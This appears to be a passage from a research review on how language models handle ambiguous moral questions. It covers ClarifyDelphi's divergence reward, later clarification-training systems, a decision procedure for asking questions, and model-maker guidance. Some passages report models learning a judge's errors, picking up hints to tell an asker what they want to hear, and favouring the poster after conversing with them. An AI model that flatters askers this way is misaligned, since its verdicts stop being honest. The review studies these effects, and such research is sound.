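The gap between people and models was widest where people agreed most. Van Nuenen takes this as a sign that models limit how directive they are no matter how clear the situation is. All four models classified the problem in another 891 posts as some kind of harm, but their leave ratio on those posts was only 0.39, compared with 0.28 on posts that none of them classified as harm. They also used nine times as much hedging language as people did on the posts they all classified as harm.

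This is the best evidence for uniform hedging, but the models' answers still varied with how clear the case was. Their leave ratios rose by 40% to 70% on the posts with strong agreement, while the human ratio rose by 50%. The models started from a lower ratio, but their proportional increase was about the same as people's. The human ratio was also bound to be high on those posts, since van Nuenen selected them for having many comments about leaving.

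The forum is not a neutral standard either, because its voting favours blunt advice and commenters hear only one side. If important details seem to be missing, there is good reason for a model not to tell a stranger to end a relationship, but it should then ask about those details, such as whether the person is safe. In one case, a partner was tracking the poster's location and restricting her friendships, and the model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how this made her feel. The question was really a suggestion to have that conversation, and it was a poor way to find out whether she was in danger.

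### Hedged wording and one-sided content

The two views seem to contradict each other partly because one concerns hedging, which is in a reply's wording, and the other concerns commitment, which is in what the reply assumes or recommends. A reply can do both. For example, "You were probably just being a protective parent" hedges but still takes the parent's side. Most of Claude's responses in Yuan and colleagues' study both hedged and committed.

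A reply can hedge and still give one-sided advice, so it may be classed as cautious if a study counts hedges but one-sided if the study examines the advice. This may be why the models van Nuenen tested seem timid and those Yuan and colleagues tested seem rash, even though both sets were giving advice about other people's behaviour. The models in van Nuenen's study hedged heavily, but they also repeatedly encouraged people to communicate and understand their partner's point of view, which assumes that the relationship is worth repairing.

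The evidence suggests that models commit to an answer too readily, at least when details are missing or facts are unknown. They usually answer incomplete questions as if they were complete and settle on one reading of another person's motives. The evidence on value conflicts is more mixed. In the CLASH benchmark, most models had trouble recognising that a character was torn, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models match human verdicts when people largely agree but tend towards the majority view when people disagree. However, models often call a controversial question debatable when they are allowed to, and they readily let someone else decide whom a car should hit.

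Both views are wrong in their strong form. Models hedge more on contested questions than on settled ones, ask for clarification more often when information is obviously missing, and can sometimes identify whether a difficulty comes from the question or from their own limited ability. But nobody has shown that they use these abilities to choose between asking a clarifying question, giving a conditional verdict and describing the conflict.

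### How much of this applies to newer models

Publication dates are a poor guide to how recent the tested models are. Su and Cardie's paper appeared in May 2026, but its models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Kirichenko and colleagues and Radharapu and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024. Van Nuenen and *Demands Are All You Need* used newer but small, cheap models. The newest models in these studies include Gemma 4 31B in *Wrong with Confidence*, Qwen3.5 in *Act or Escalate?*, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in Ren and colleagues' benchmark. None of the studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026.

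Greater capability alone may not help much. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The results for reasoning models are more worrying, because the leading models now reason at length before they answer. But the decline may come from particular training methods rather than reasoning itself. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had an average recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69 and far above the two open reasoning models.

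Instructions can also change the behaviour without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often, with little loss of precision, when a system prompt told them to question false assumptions and ask for clarification. The gap in hedging between models and people shrank by 48% when van Nuenen asked the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would. A chatbot's developer can therefore make the same model more or less likely to ask the parent how old the daughter is, and test results from one set of instructions may not hold under another.

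## Training a model to ask before it judges

Instructing a model to ask more questions doesn't help it work out which question matters, but training can if it rewards questions whose answers would change the verdict. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of training for moral questions. Its system is old and small, but it is still the main example, and a larger model trained the same way would have most of the same problems.

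### The judge inside ClarifyDelphi

ClarifyDelphi gets its verdicts from another model, Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi to predict how people would judge short descriptions of everyday acts (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi's verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong", but it changes to "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child and back to "it's wrong" if the purpose is to please a child.

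Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments and matched 92.8% of the ones held back for testing. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the judgments came mainly from educated white Americans, and that Delphi has pervasive biases and little cultural awareness. GPT-4 matched 79.5% of the test judgments without seeing any examples, but the comparison favors Delphi because it had trained on judgments from the same collection.

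Delphi responds to context that a user supplies but never asks for any. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is normally kind, but if the person is a toddler and the user doesn't say so, Delphi has no way to find out.

### How the reward works

ClarifyDelphi adds a question generator, a language model with 770 million parameters. For each practice situation, such as offering someone a cup of coffee, training goes through these steps:

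1. The generator writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. A second model imagines two answers, a strengthener ("a colleague") and a weakener ("a toddler"). A filter removes answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. A third model merges each answer with the situation, giving "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi assigns each merged sentence probabilities of being "bad", "ok" and "good".
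5. The generator earns a reward that depends on how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two verdict distributions and $H$ is entropy, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Suppose there are only two verdicts. If one answer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is an even split, which has an entropy of one bit. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. If the answers instead give 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is only about 0.01 bits. "When did you offer it?" would probably get a reward closer to 0.01 than to 0.531, since the time of day rarely affects whether offering coffee is wrong.

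If the two answers are equally likely, this divergence equals the mutual information between the answer and the verdict. In the worked example of the parent's question, nobody said "wrong" when the daughter was 8, and 75% did when she was 15. The divergence between those distributions is 0.549 bits, which is the amount of uncertainty that her age accounted for. The reward therefore favours the question that would remove the most uncertainty, though the estimate uses Delphi's verdicts rather than human ones and considers only two imagined answers.

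The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The generator writes many questions, and PPO makes those whose reward was higher than expected more likely. PPO limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages the generator from drifting far from its starting point. Without that penalty, the generator might produce odd strings of words that confuse Delphi.

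### The questions people asked

Before using reinforcement learning, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the generator to imitate questions written by people. They showed 6,425 situations to crowdworkers in the United States, and five workers each wrote one question per situation. The workers imagined that a friend or colleague was asking them for advice, and tried to write a question whose answer might change their judgment. In the example they received, someone says "I married my sister's friend", and a good question is what the sister thinks about it.

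Two or more of the five workers wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. For "tipping people decently", three asked in some way about the quality of the service, one asked what the people had done, and one asked whether the tipper could afford it. Researchers therefore can't grade a model's question by checking it against a single correct one.

GPT-3 generated a second, larger set from the strengtheners and weakeners that Rudinger and colleagues had collected. Given an added detail, it wrote a question which that detail would answer. This produced about 80,000 combinations of a situation, a type of update, a question and an answer. For "your kids should be your number one priority", GPT-3 wrote "What are your kids' ages?" for both the weakener, that they are adults, and the strengthener, that they are toddlers. In 53% of the situations, at least one question worked for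 both types of update.

### Better questions, according to people

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the system on 500 new situations. Raters gave a verdict on each situation and read a question the system had generated about it. They then said whether they could think of an answer that would make them surer of their verdict, and whether they could think of one that would reverse it. The last two columns of the table show the results for the same questions with Delphi as the judge.

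| Method | Raters imagined both answers | Raters imagined a reversing answer | Average divergence for Delphi | Answers that flipped Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 47% | 0.191 | 25% |
| Always ask "why" | 37% | 41% | 0.159 | 22% |
| Rank questions by Delphi's divergence | 35% | 37% | 0.259 | 33% |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 34% | 37% | 0.144 | 21% |
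| Pick the question a classifier finds most relevant | 33% | 36% | 0.138 | 21% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of ClarifyDelphi's questions with both kinds of answer from 34% to 44%, but raters still couldn't think of a reversing answer to more than half of them. Most of the questions therefore weren't about a missing detail, or at least not one the raters could see.

Always asking "why" did surprisingly well. Many moral judgments depend on motives, and people can easily imagine a good or bad reason for almost anything. A parent asked "Why did you read them?" may well mention the stranger but might leave out the daughter's age.

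The ranking method wrote questions with 14 different openings, such as "what", "who" and "did", and chose the one with the highest divergence according to Delphi. Its questions scored much higher on divergence than ClarifyDelphi's, but people could imagine both kinds of answer to only 35% of them, so divergence did not reliably measure what it was supposed to.

A question can score highly because its answer matters, or because Delphi misjudges one of the merged sentences. Choosing the highest-scoring of 14 questions favours both kinds. If Delphi's errors gave one in ten poor questions a high score, a set of 13 poor questions would contain at least one of these about 75% of the time. Bad imagined answers also contributed, since the share fell to 30% when the researchers turned off the filter that removes contradictory and empty answers.

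ClarifyDelphi trained on the same flawed scores, so it is less obvious why it did better with people. Delphi's isolated mistakes may have had little effect when averaged over thousands of situations, and the penalty for drifting may have kept ClarifyDelphi's questions close to ones people had written. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they acknowledge that Delphi's probabilities aren't always well calibrated and that relying on them could spread errors. A higher reward is poor evidence of better questions unless people also find them better.

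### What the reward leaves out

ClarifyDelphi asks a question about every situation, so it never learns when a question is needed. The crowdworkers' instructions give "trying to poison your child" as a case where no answer could plausibly change anyone's mind. Workers could tick a box to mark such cases, but they still had to write a question. The reward also compares questions only with each other, never with the option of not asking. In conversation, the system stops after three turns because the merged sentences start to deteriorate, not because it has determined that it has enough information.

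The model also doesn't learn whether the asker could know the answer. For "agreeing to go out with someone who bullied you", it asked "Why are they bullying you?", a question about another person's motive. The reward can encourage questions the asker can't answer. In the worked example, once the parent has said that the daughter is 15, all the judges say "wrong" if the stranger is harmless, and half do if he is dangerous. The divergence is 0.311 bits, so "Is he dangerous?" would earn a good reward even though the parent doesn't know.

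One repair would be to let the simulated asker say "I don't know". If the chance of that reply is $u$, whatever the truth, and $c$ is the cost of bothering the asker, the value of a question becomes

$$(1-u)\,\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) - c$$

If 95% of parents couldn't say whether the man was dangerous, asking about it would be worth only about 0.016 bits before subtracting the penalty for asking. Asking the daughter's age would still be worth 0.549 bits, since every parent knows it. Not asking is worth zero, so a penalty $c$ of 0.1 bits would be enough to make the model ask about her age and not about the man's intentions. This is only a sketch, and choosing $c$ would take some judgment, but it shows that the problem isn't inherent in rewarding divergence.

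Weighting the two answers equally also gives too much reward to questions about unlikely circumstances. The answer to "Did a kidnapper order you to read them?" could reverse almost anyone's verdict. If the probability of a "wrong" verdict is 0.9 after one answer and 0.1 after the other, the question receives a reward of 0.531 bits. But if one parent in a hundred had been under such orders, which is surely an overestimate, the answer would reduce uncertainty by only 0.025 bits on average. The reward has no term for how plausible an answer is, so it depends on the answer generator to avoid far-fetched ones.

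Finally, Delphi can hide a value conflict because it acts as a single judge. Suppose someone says, "I reported my neighbour to the authorities." Half of people would approve if the neighbour was building without a permit and disapprove if the neighbour was sheltering a migrant, and the other half would hold the opposite view. A model that predicted these opinions perfectly would give a 50% chance of "wrong" in both cases. The divergence would be zero, so ClarifyDelphi would learn not to ask what the neighbour had done, even though every person's verdict depends on the answer. Calculating the divergence for each person and then averaging would give one bit, but that requires knowing how the same people judge both versions, and Delphi gives only one set of probabilities for each version.

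### Moral contexts without questions

An overlapping group of researchers later trained a model to write the missing details itself. The model in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) produces contexts that make an act more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. It is also less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire could burn out of control.

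They started with contexts from GPT-3 and trained a second model, the critic, to imitate human ratings of whether a context did what it was meant to. A small student model learned from the contexts that passed, wrote new ones, and trained on the best of those, with a filter to remove repetition. The resulting dataset has 115,000 actions and 578,000 contexts. In a check of 1,000 samples, people rated 85.9% of the contexts as valid.

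The student's improvement over GPT-3 was larger by the critic's measure than by human ratings. The critic accepted 53% of GPT-3's top-ranked contexts and 86% of the final student's, while the human rating rose from 56% to 71%. The student was trained on examples the critic selected, so it probably learned some of the critic's mistakes, much as the ranking method learned some of Delphi's. The student also scored higher than GPT-4, 86% to 77%, but only the critic evaluated that comparison.

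The contexts the system generates could suggest details for a model to ask about, although the system itself asks no questions. Its typical errors could lead to poor questions. One context it generated for staying up all night was "while in a relationship", which is trivial, and one for joining a chess team was that all the team's members had been convicted of serious crimes, which is unlikely.

The data again leave out most value conflict, because the majority rating of three crowdworkers decided the label for each of the critic's training examples, and the critic was tested only on examples on which all three agreed. Rao and colleagues recognise that groups will disagree about whether some contexts make an act better or worse.

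A model can also ask about the user's values instead of the details of a case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, then predict their verdicts on new cases. Across this and two non-moral tasks, such questioning often revealed more than people's written descriptions of what they wanted. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to ask questions but didn't train it to do so. The method suits predicting what a particular person would say, which isn't always what someone asking for moral advice needs.

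### Rewarding what happens after the question

Most work on training models to ask has moved to factual questions and practical tasks, which have correct answers to check against. This work has made more progress on teaching models when to ask.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary training discourages questions because raters compare single replies without seeing the conversation that would follow. So they simulated the rest of the conversation. They created one simulated user for each correct answer that people had given to an ambiguous question, and scored a reply by the share of those users who got the answer they wanted.

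For the parent's question, this might involve four simulated parents. Three have a daughter for whom the right verdict is "permissible", and one has a daughter for whom it is "wrong". Replying "permissible" immediately satisfies 75% of them, but asking the daughter's age can satisfy all four, so asking is the better response. If all four deserved the same verdict, a correct immediate answer would do as well as a question. The researchers prefer the direct answer when the two tie, so the model isn't rewarded for asking about details that don't change the verdict.

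Three small models trained this way asked better questions. When they always asked before answering, they scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 out of 100 for matching the correct answers, compared with 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when an ordinary reward model had ranked the questions. They learned much less about when to ask. When the Llama 2 version could choose whether to ask, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. It was somewhat better at predicting when it would answer a clear question correctly without asking first.

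The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Always asking raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, even though these questions supposedly had nothing to clarify. GPT-4 played the users and knew the correct answer when it wrote their replies. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the rest could still contain hints. This would be a serious problem in moral training, because a real parent doesn't know the right verdict but often hopes for a particular one. A model that had learned to pick up hints might only find out what the parent wanted to hear.

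### Separate rewards for when and what

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used separate rewards for the two skills in a system called CIGAsk. To reward a good question, they measure how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

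If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the standard stays the same during training.

The other reward depends on whether people have labelled the question ambiguous. If it is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. If it is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering directly. The table shows how often different methods asked on a test about financial tables, where a question might omit the year.

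| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed always to ask first | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed to choose whether to ask | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, 3 billion parameters | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| CIGAsk, 7 billion parameters | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Only CIGAsk asked for clarification more often when a question was ambiguous than when it was clear. When the researchers removed the reward for timing, the larger model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions, so learning to write good clarifying questions did not by itself teach it when to ask. CIGAsk still asked too often, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, and at these rates about six in ten of its clarifying questions would go to people who had already been clear.

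Imitation can work better than reinforcement learning for teaching a model how many questions to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) studies dialogues in which a model must work out which object somebody means. It reports that an untrained model allowed to ask questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for never asking. In episodes that needed three questions, a model trained by imitation stopped after the right number 66.7% of the time, compared with 34.2% for one trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method. But imitation taught CIGAsk's base model never to ask, so the example conversations presumably matter a great deal.

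Other recent systems differ mainly in what they ask about. *SpeakRL* (2025) gives a model separate markers for private reasoning and for questions to the user, so that training can reward the timing of a question. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an assistant for long research tasks to ask about the most critical missing fact and suggest two or three possible answers. That format would suit a question about the daughter's age, but suggesting answers to why the parent looked might lead the parent to give a reason that wasn't theirs.

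*Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains models to ask about images that lack context, and warns that such models could burden users or draw sensitive information out of them. The warning applies even more to moral advice, where the useful questions are often about families, money or sex. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to list the possible interpretations and answer each one instead of asking, which is close to giving a conditional verdict.

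### Knowing how much is missing

Most of these systems learn to ask one or two questions, but a moral story can leave out several details at once. In August 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested how models handle problems with several missing details in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and none about morality.

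For each problem in the more structured subjects, the researchers calculate $k$, the smallest number of unknown values that would be certain to settle the answer. For example, a model might have to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always settle the answer, so $k$ is 3. The model may need fewer questions if it learns early that the animal has gills, because only the shark does.

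The models almost always detected that something was missing. On logic problems, they classed an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time on average. But they were bad at judging how much was missing. When two facts were needed, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. In conversation, they often stopped asking questions too soon.

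Models probably notice gaps more often in MT-InfoSeek than in ordinary conversation, because it presents each problem as something to investigate and lets them request facts. But even a model prompted to look for gaps can miss the second one. It might ask how old the daughter is, learn that she is 15, and give a verdict without asking why the parent was worried.

On logic problems that needed at least two facts, models that asked an unhelpful first question but a useful second one got enough information almost as often as those whose first question was useful. The difference was at most five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. The order of questions did matter in the medical problems, where one finding determines which test makes sense next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they collected every fact they needed.

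Huang and colleagues also distinguish getting enough information from giving the right answer, which earlier tests often failed to do. In one medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model was right in roughly 60 to 70% of cases before asking anything. Someone who looked only at its answers would have thought it was good at gathering information. Similarly, a model could reach the popular verdict on the parent by assuming that the daughter is of the most common kind.

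The benchmark's definition of sufficiency fails when values conflict. In the worked example, judges remain evenly divided over the case of a 15-year-old whose correspondent is dangerous. No set of facts is guaranteed to settle the verdict, so $k$ doesn't exist. A model trained to ask questions until the answer is determined would keep questioning the parent in this example for as long as the parent kept replying.

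### Why there is no moral successor yet

None of the 2025 and 2026 clarification systems described here trains on moral questions, and ClarifyDelphi appears to be the only published system trained to ask clarifying questions to reach a moral verdict. One likely reason is that the newer methods require information that moral datasets rarely contain. CIGAsk requires a correct answer to every question and a label for whether the question is ambiguous. A developer could use the majority verdict as the correct answer, but training would then reward questions that lead towards the majority's view, even when people disagree about values.

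The "ambiguous" label is also a problem. If it means only that judges disagree, the model gets the same bonus for asking a question when values conflict as when a detail such as someone's age is missing, and it will learn to question people who have already given all the relevant details. The Reddit forum's "not enough info" votes would be better labels, but they are rare.

A more promising source would be verdicts from the same people on several versions of a story, with a record of which facts the asker could have supplied. The variants that Morlat and colleagues collected are a small step towards this. Current models would also be far better than the models Pyatkin and colleagues had at generating possible answers and merging them into a story. The hardest part of building a successor now is therefore probably deciding whose verdicts should count in the reward.

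## Choosing between a question, a conditional answer and an account of the conflict

Even when a model detects that the daughter's age is missing, answering straight away may be better than asking for it. The choice depends on how much the parent's answer would improve the reply and on the drawbacks of asking.

### What a question is worth

Paek and Horvitz (2013), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, designed a spoken dialogue system around the idea that conversation is decision making under uncertainty. Seen this way, asking a question is an action with a benefit and a cost. Its value is the expected quality of the best response after the answer, minus the quality of the best response now, minus the cost of asking:

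$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{r} U(r \mid s,a)\Big] - \max_{r} U(r \mid s) - c$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ the scenario as described, $a$ the asker's answer, $r$ a possible response, $U$ its expected quality and $c$ the penalty for asking.

In the worked example, the daughter is equally likely to be 8 or 15, and 37.5% of all verdicts are "wrong". Suppose a verdict counts as right if a randomly chosen judge agrees with it. If the model asks nothing, its best verdict is "not wrong", which is right 62.5% of the time.

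If the parent says she is 8, "not wrong" is always right. If the parent says she is 15, the best verdict is "wrong", which is right 75% of the time. Asking her age therefore raises average accuracy by 25 percentage points, to 87.5%, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

| What the model learns | Agreement before | Agreement after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her age | 62.5% | 87.5% | 0.954 bits | 0.406 bits |
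| Whether he is dangerous, if her age is unknown | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.954 bits | 0.906 bits |
| Whether he is dangerous, if she is 15 | 75% | 75% | 0.811 bits | 0.500 bits |

Learning whether the stranger is dangerous lowers the entropy but never raises the model's expected accuracy. When the daughter is 15, the verdict "wrong" is correct 100% of the time if he is harmless and 50% of the time if he is dangerous. That averages 75%, which is what the model could expect without knowing. No other verdict does better in either case, so the model has no reason to change its answer.

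This depends on the numbers. If only 40% of judges condemned the parent when the man was dangerous, the model would switch to "not wrong" in that case. Knowing whether he was dangerous would then raise its expected agreement from 70% to 80%.

### When two questions are worth more than one

A model that evaluates questions one at a time can also miss useful ones. Suppose everyone agrees that the parent did right only if the daughter was young enough to need supervision and the parent had a specific reason to worry. Each condition independently holds half the time. Without asking any questions, a model that answers "wrong" will be correct 75% of the time. Learning about only one condition leaves expected agreement at 75%, but learning about both raises it to 100%. If we subtract five points for each question, asking both still gives a net gain of 15 points, even though asking either one alone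 gives a net loss of five.

The first of these questions lowers entropy from 0.811 bits to 0.5 and leaves agreement at 75%, as in the last row of the table. Here the remaining half a bit comes from a missing detail, so another question can remove it, whereas for the 15-year-old and the stranger it comes from value conflict, which no question about the facts will resolve. Whether to keep asking therefore depends on the source of the remaining uncertainty as well as its size.

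Entropy is still the right measure when the model's reply estimates opinion, such as "about 75% of people would call this wrong." Learning about the stranger would let the model correct that estimate to 100% or 50%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probability estimates, the expected improvement in an accurate estimate's score equals the fall in entropy. ClarifyDelphi's reward therefore suits predicting opinion better than choosing a verdict.

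A fact can also be valuable for advice even when it is useless for a verdict. Suppose the parent hasn't yet read the messages, the breach of privacy has a badness of 4, and there is a 30% chance that reading would avert a harm of 10. Not reading has an expected badness of 3 and reading has a badness of 4, so the parent should not read them. If the police could say for certain whether reading would avert the harm, the parent would read only in that 30% of cases, and the expected badness would fall to 1.2. The information would therefore be worth up to 1.8 units. The model can't get it from the parent, but it can tell the parent that contacting the police is worthwhile.

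Agreement with a random judge is a crude measure of a reply's quality. A reply scores higher if it sides with the majority, and gets no credit for explaining a conflict without choosing a side. The measure can help a model decide whether to ask a question, but not what kind of answer to give afterwards.

### A procedure for replying

The following procedure uses each kind of reply where it can help:

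1. Consider the plausible values of each unstated fact, and keep the facts that could change the verdict or the advice.
2. Ask about the ones the asker can probably supply, starting with the most valuable. Stop when no further question, or combination of questions, is worth its cost.
3. For facts that nobody in the conversation knows, give a verdict for each possibility, with probabilities if there is evidence for them. Look for an action that makes sense in every case.
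4. If people would still disagree after all this, describe the considerations on each side. Then ask about the asker's own priorities or take a reasoned position, if either would help.

In an urgent case, the model may need to give advice before it asks questions. If the man has asked the daughter to meet him tonight, the model should first tell the parent how to keep her safe.

The choice in the last step depends partly on whose interests are at stake. The asker's priorities can settle many choices about their own life, such as whether to accept lower pay to live near old friends, but not whether the parent wronged the daughter, because her claim to privacy is no weaker if the parent doesn't care about it. A reasoned position is more useful when the considerations clearly favor one side, or when the asker wants to know what the model thinks.

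The following case involves all three sources of ambiguity. A woman's father has dementia and keeps asking where his wife is, though she died two years ago. The woman tells him that his wife is at the shops, and asks a model whether this is wrong.

The main missing details are how he reacts to the truth and whether he ever said how he would want to be treated. The model should ask about his reaction first, because if he takes the news calmly, most people would presumably say to tell him the truth, and the model could stop asking questions. Suppose she replies that he wept as if hearing it for the first time, forgot within an hour and asked again. The model then asks about his wishes, and she says that he never discussed them.

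What he would have wanted and whether he partly notices the lie are now unknown facts. The model can still give a conditional verdict. If he settles when he hears that his wife is at the shops, there is a good case for saying it, but if he then waits anxiously at the window, the lie is causing distress and loses most of its justification. The woman can watch how he reacts. She could also ask him to talk about his wife, which neither deceives him nor breaks the news again. That won't always satisfy him, but it is worth trying either way.

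Suppose the lie comforts him and he never suspects it. Some people will still object that a man who can't check what he hears has a special claim to honesty. Others will say that honesty matters because it helps people understand their lives and make decisions, and this truth no longer helps him do either. The woman's own priorities don't determine what she owes him, but his character might matter. The case for telling him would be stronger if he always insisted on hearing bad news, so considering the value conflict has revealed another missing detail, which she can supply.

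If she asks the model for its view, it could say it leans towards the comforting lie, because hearing the truth makes him grieve again each time without giving him any lasting understanding. It should add that someone who puts honesty first could reasonably disagree.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, one of the five values, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty bears most directly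 on unknown facts, and human agency on value conflicts.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the guidance on unclear requests, which is that a model should cover the different possibilities if it can and seek clarification as needed. This guidance concerns what users want done, but a parent can make it clear that they want a verdict and still leave out the daughter's age.

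Mowshowitz also quotes a passage on helping people reflect. A model can point out consequences a user has overlooked, such as the regret that might follow an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. In the parent's case, the model could describe how the daughter might feel, but shouldn't assume the parent will regret reading the messages.

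The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommended clarifying questions where a model might misunderstand the user's goals. Where the model might make errors in carrying out the task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medication, the recommended responses included expressing uncertainty. This distinction only loosely resembles the one between a missing detail and an unknown fact, since a pharmacist would know the right dose. According to Mowshowitz, the new version replaces this list of risks with categories that no longer separate misaligned goals from execution errors, a distinction he would have kept.

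Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the document, calls for judgment and nuance, including where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement. The constitution's honesty section, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, says Claude should be calibrated and non-manipulative, among other things. Calibration matters most when facts are unknown, and avoiding manipulation when values conflict.

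In these passages, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sorts unclear moral questions into missing details, unknown facts and value conflicts, or assigns a kind of reply to each. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule that matched each of the three to a reply would fit more naturally into OpenAI's approach. Anthropic would presumably treat telling them apart as part of the good judgment it hopes Claude will have.

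Written guidance is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude might not always live up to the document's ideals.

### Prompting a model to stay uncertain

A prompt can make models write about uncertainty before they choose an action. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, told models to reason about moral dilemmas in five steps: name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the outcome, project the consequences two steps ahead, state what is uncertain, and then choose an action. They tested this on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models from three companies.

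With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 72% of a model's responses committed to an action without first including any explicit unknowns or hedges. The new prompt reduced this to between 1% and 24%, depending on the model. It also reduced the share of responses that mentioned at most one affected party from as much as 31% to under 1%.

Some of this improvement is the model complying with the prompt, which requires a section on uncertainty. The measure also counts any hedge, so "perhaps she will be upset" scores the same as noticing that the daughter's age is missing. The prompt has the model end by committing to an action, whereas the procedure sometimes requires it to stop and ask. Still, the prompt helps with the step of listing possible gaps and needs no extra training.

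Greco, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying with the Uncertainty*, compared three strategies for a model acting as a moral adviser over a whole conversation. The perspective-multiplying strategy involves adding viewpoints, the tension-preserving strategy keeping a conflict open, and the process-reflecting strategy reflecting on how the person is thinking. The controls were an adviser with no special strategy, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. Another language model played the person seeking advice about a dilemma, and filled in questionnaires before and after the conversation.

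All six kinds of adviser produced distinguishable conversations. The three uncertainty strategies didn't differ in how much the simulated people revised their views, but they differed in the quality of engagement they sustained. A developer choosing between them therefore needs to consider more than whether people change their minds. For example, a parent might reach the same verdict after any of the three conversations but understand the daughter's objection better after one of them.

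The obvious weakness is that no people took part in the conversations. Greco and colleagues found that no single model was best at playing the user. Open models reproduced human ambiguity through differences between personas, as if each person had a firm view but they disagreed, while closed models did so through hedging within each persona, as if each person were torn. Declarative persona descriptions better captured the initial variety of opinion, while narrative ones led to more realistic changes of belief. Results that depend on the choice of model and persona description may not hold for real parents.

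The three strategies also suit value conflict better than missing details. Leaving a tension unresolved is unhelpful if everyone would agree once they knew that the daughter was eight.

### How conversation can bias the verdict

The formula for a question's value assumes that the model will use the answer well. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *BayesBench* that talking to the person involved can itself affect a model's judgment. They split each of 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole into segments and gave these to the model one at a time. At intervals they measured the probability that the model gave to the poster being at fault, rotating the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first one.

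In the passive condition, the model read the segments with only neutral acknowledgments between them. In the active condition, another model played the poster and turned each segment into a chat message. The model under test replied as an adviser. The simulated poster was neutral, accepted some blame or defended their conduct. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

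Models that conversed with the poster gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault than models that only read the same evidence. The bias was strongest early on, when the segments mostly gave background. It shrank in larger models as more evidence arrived, while smaller models tended to keep favoring the poster.
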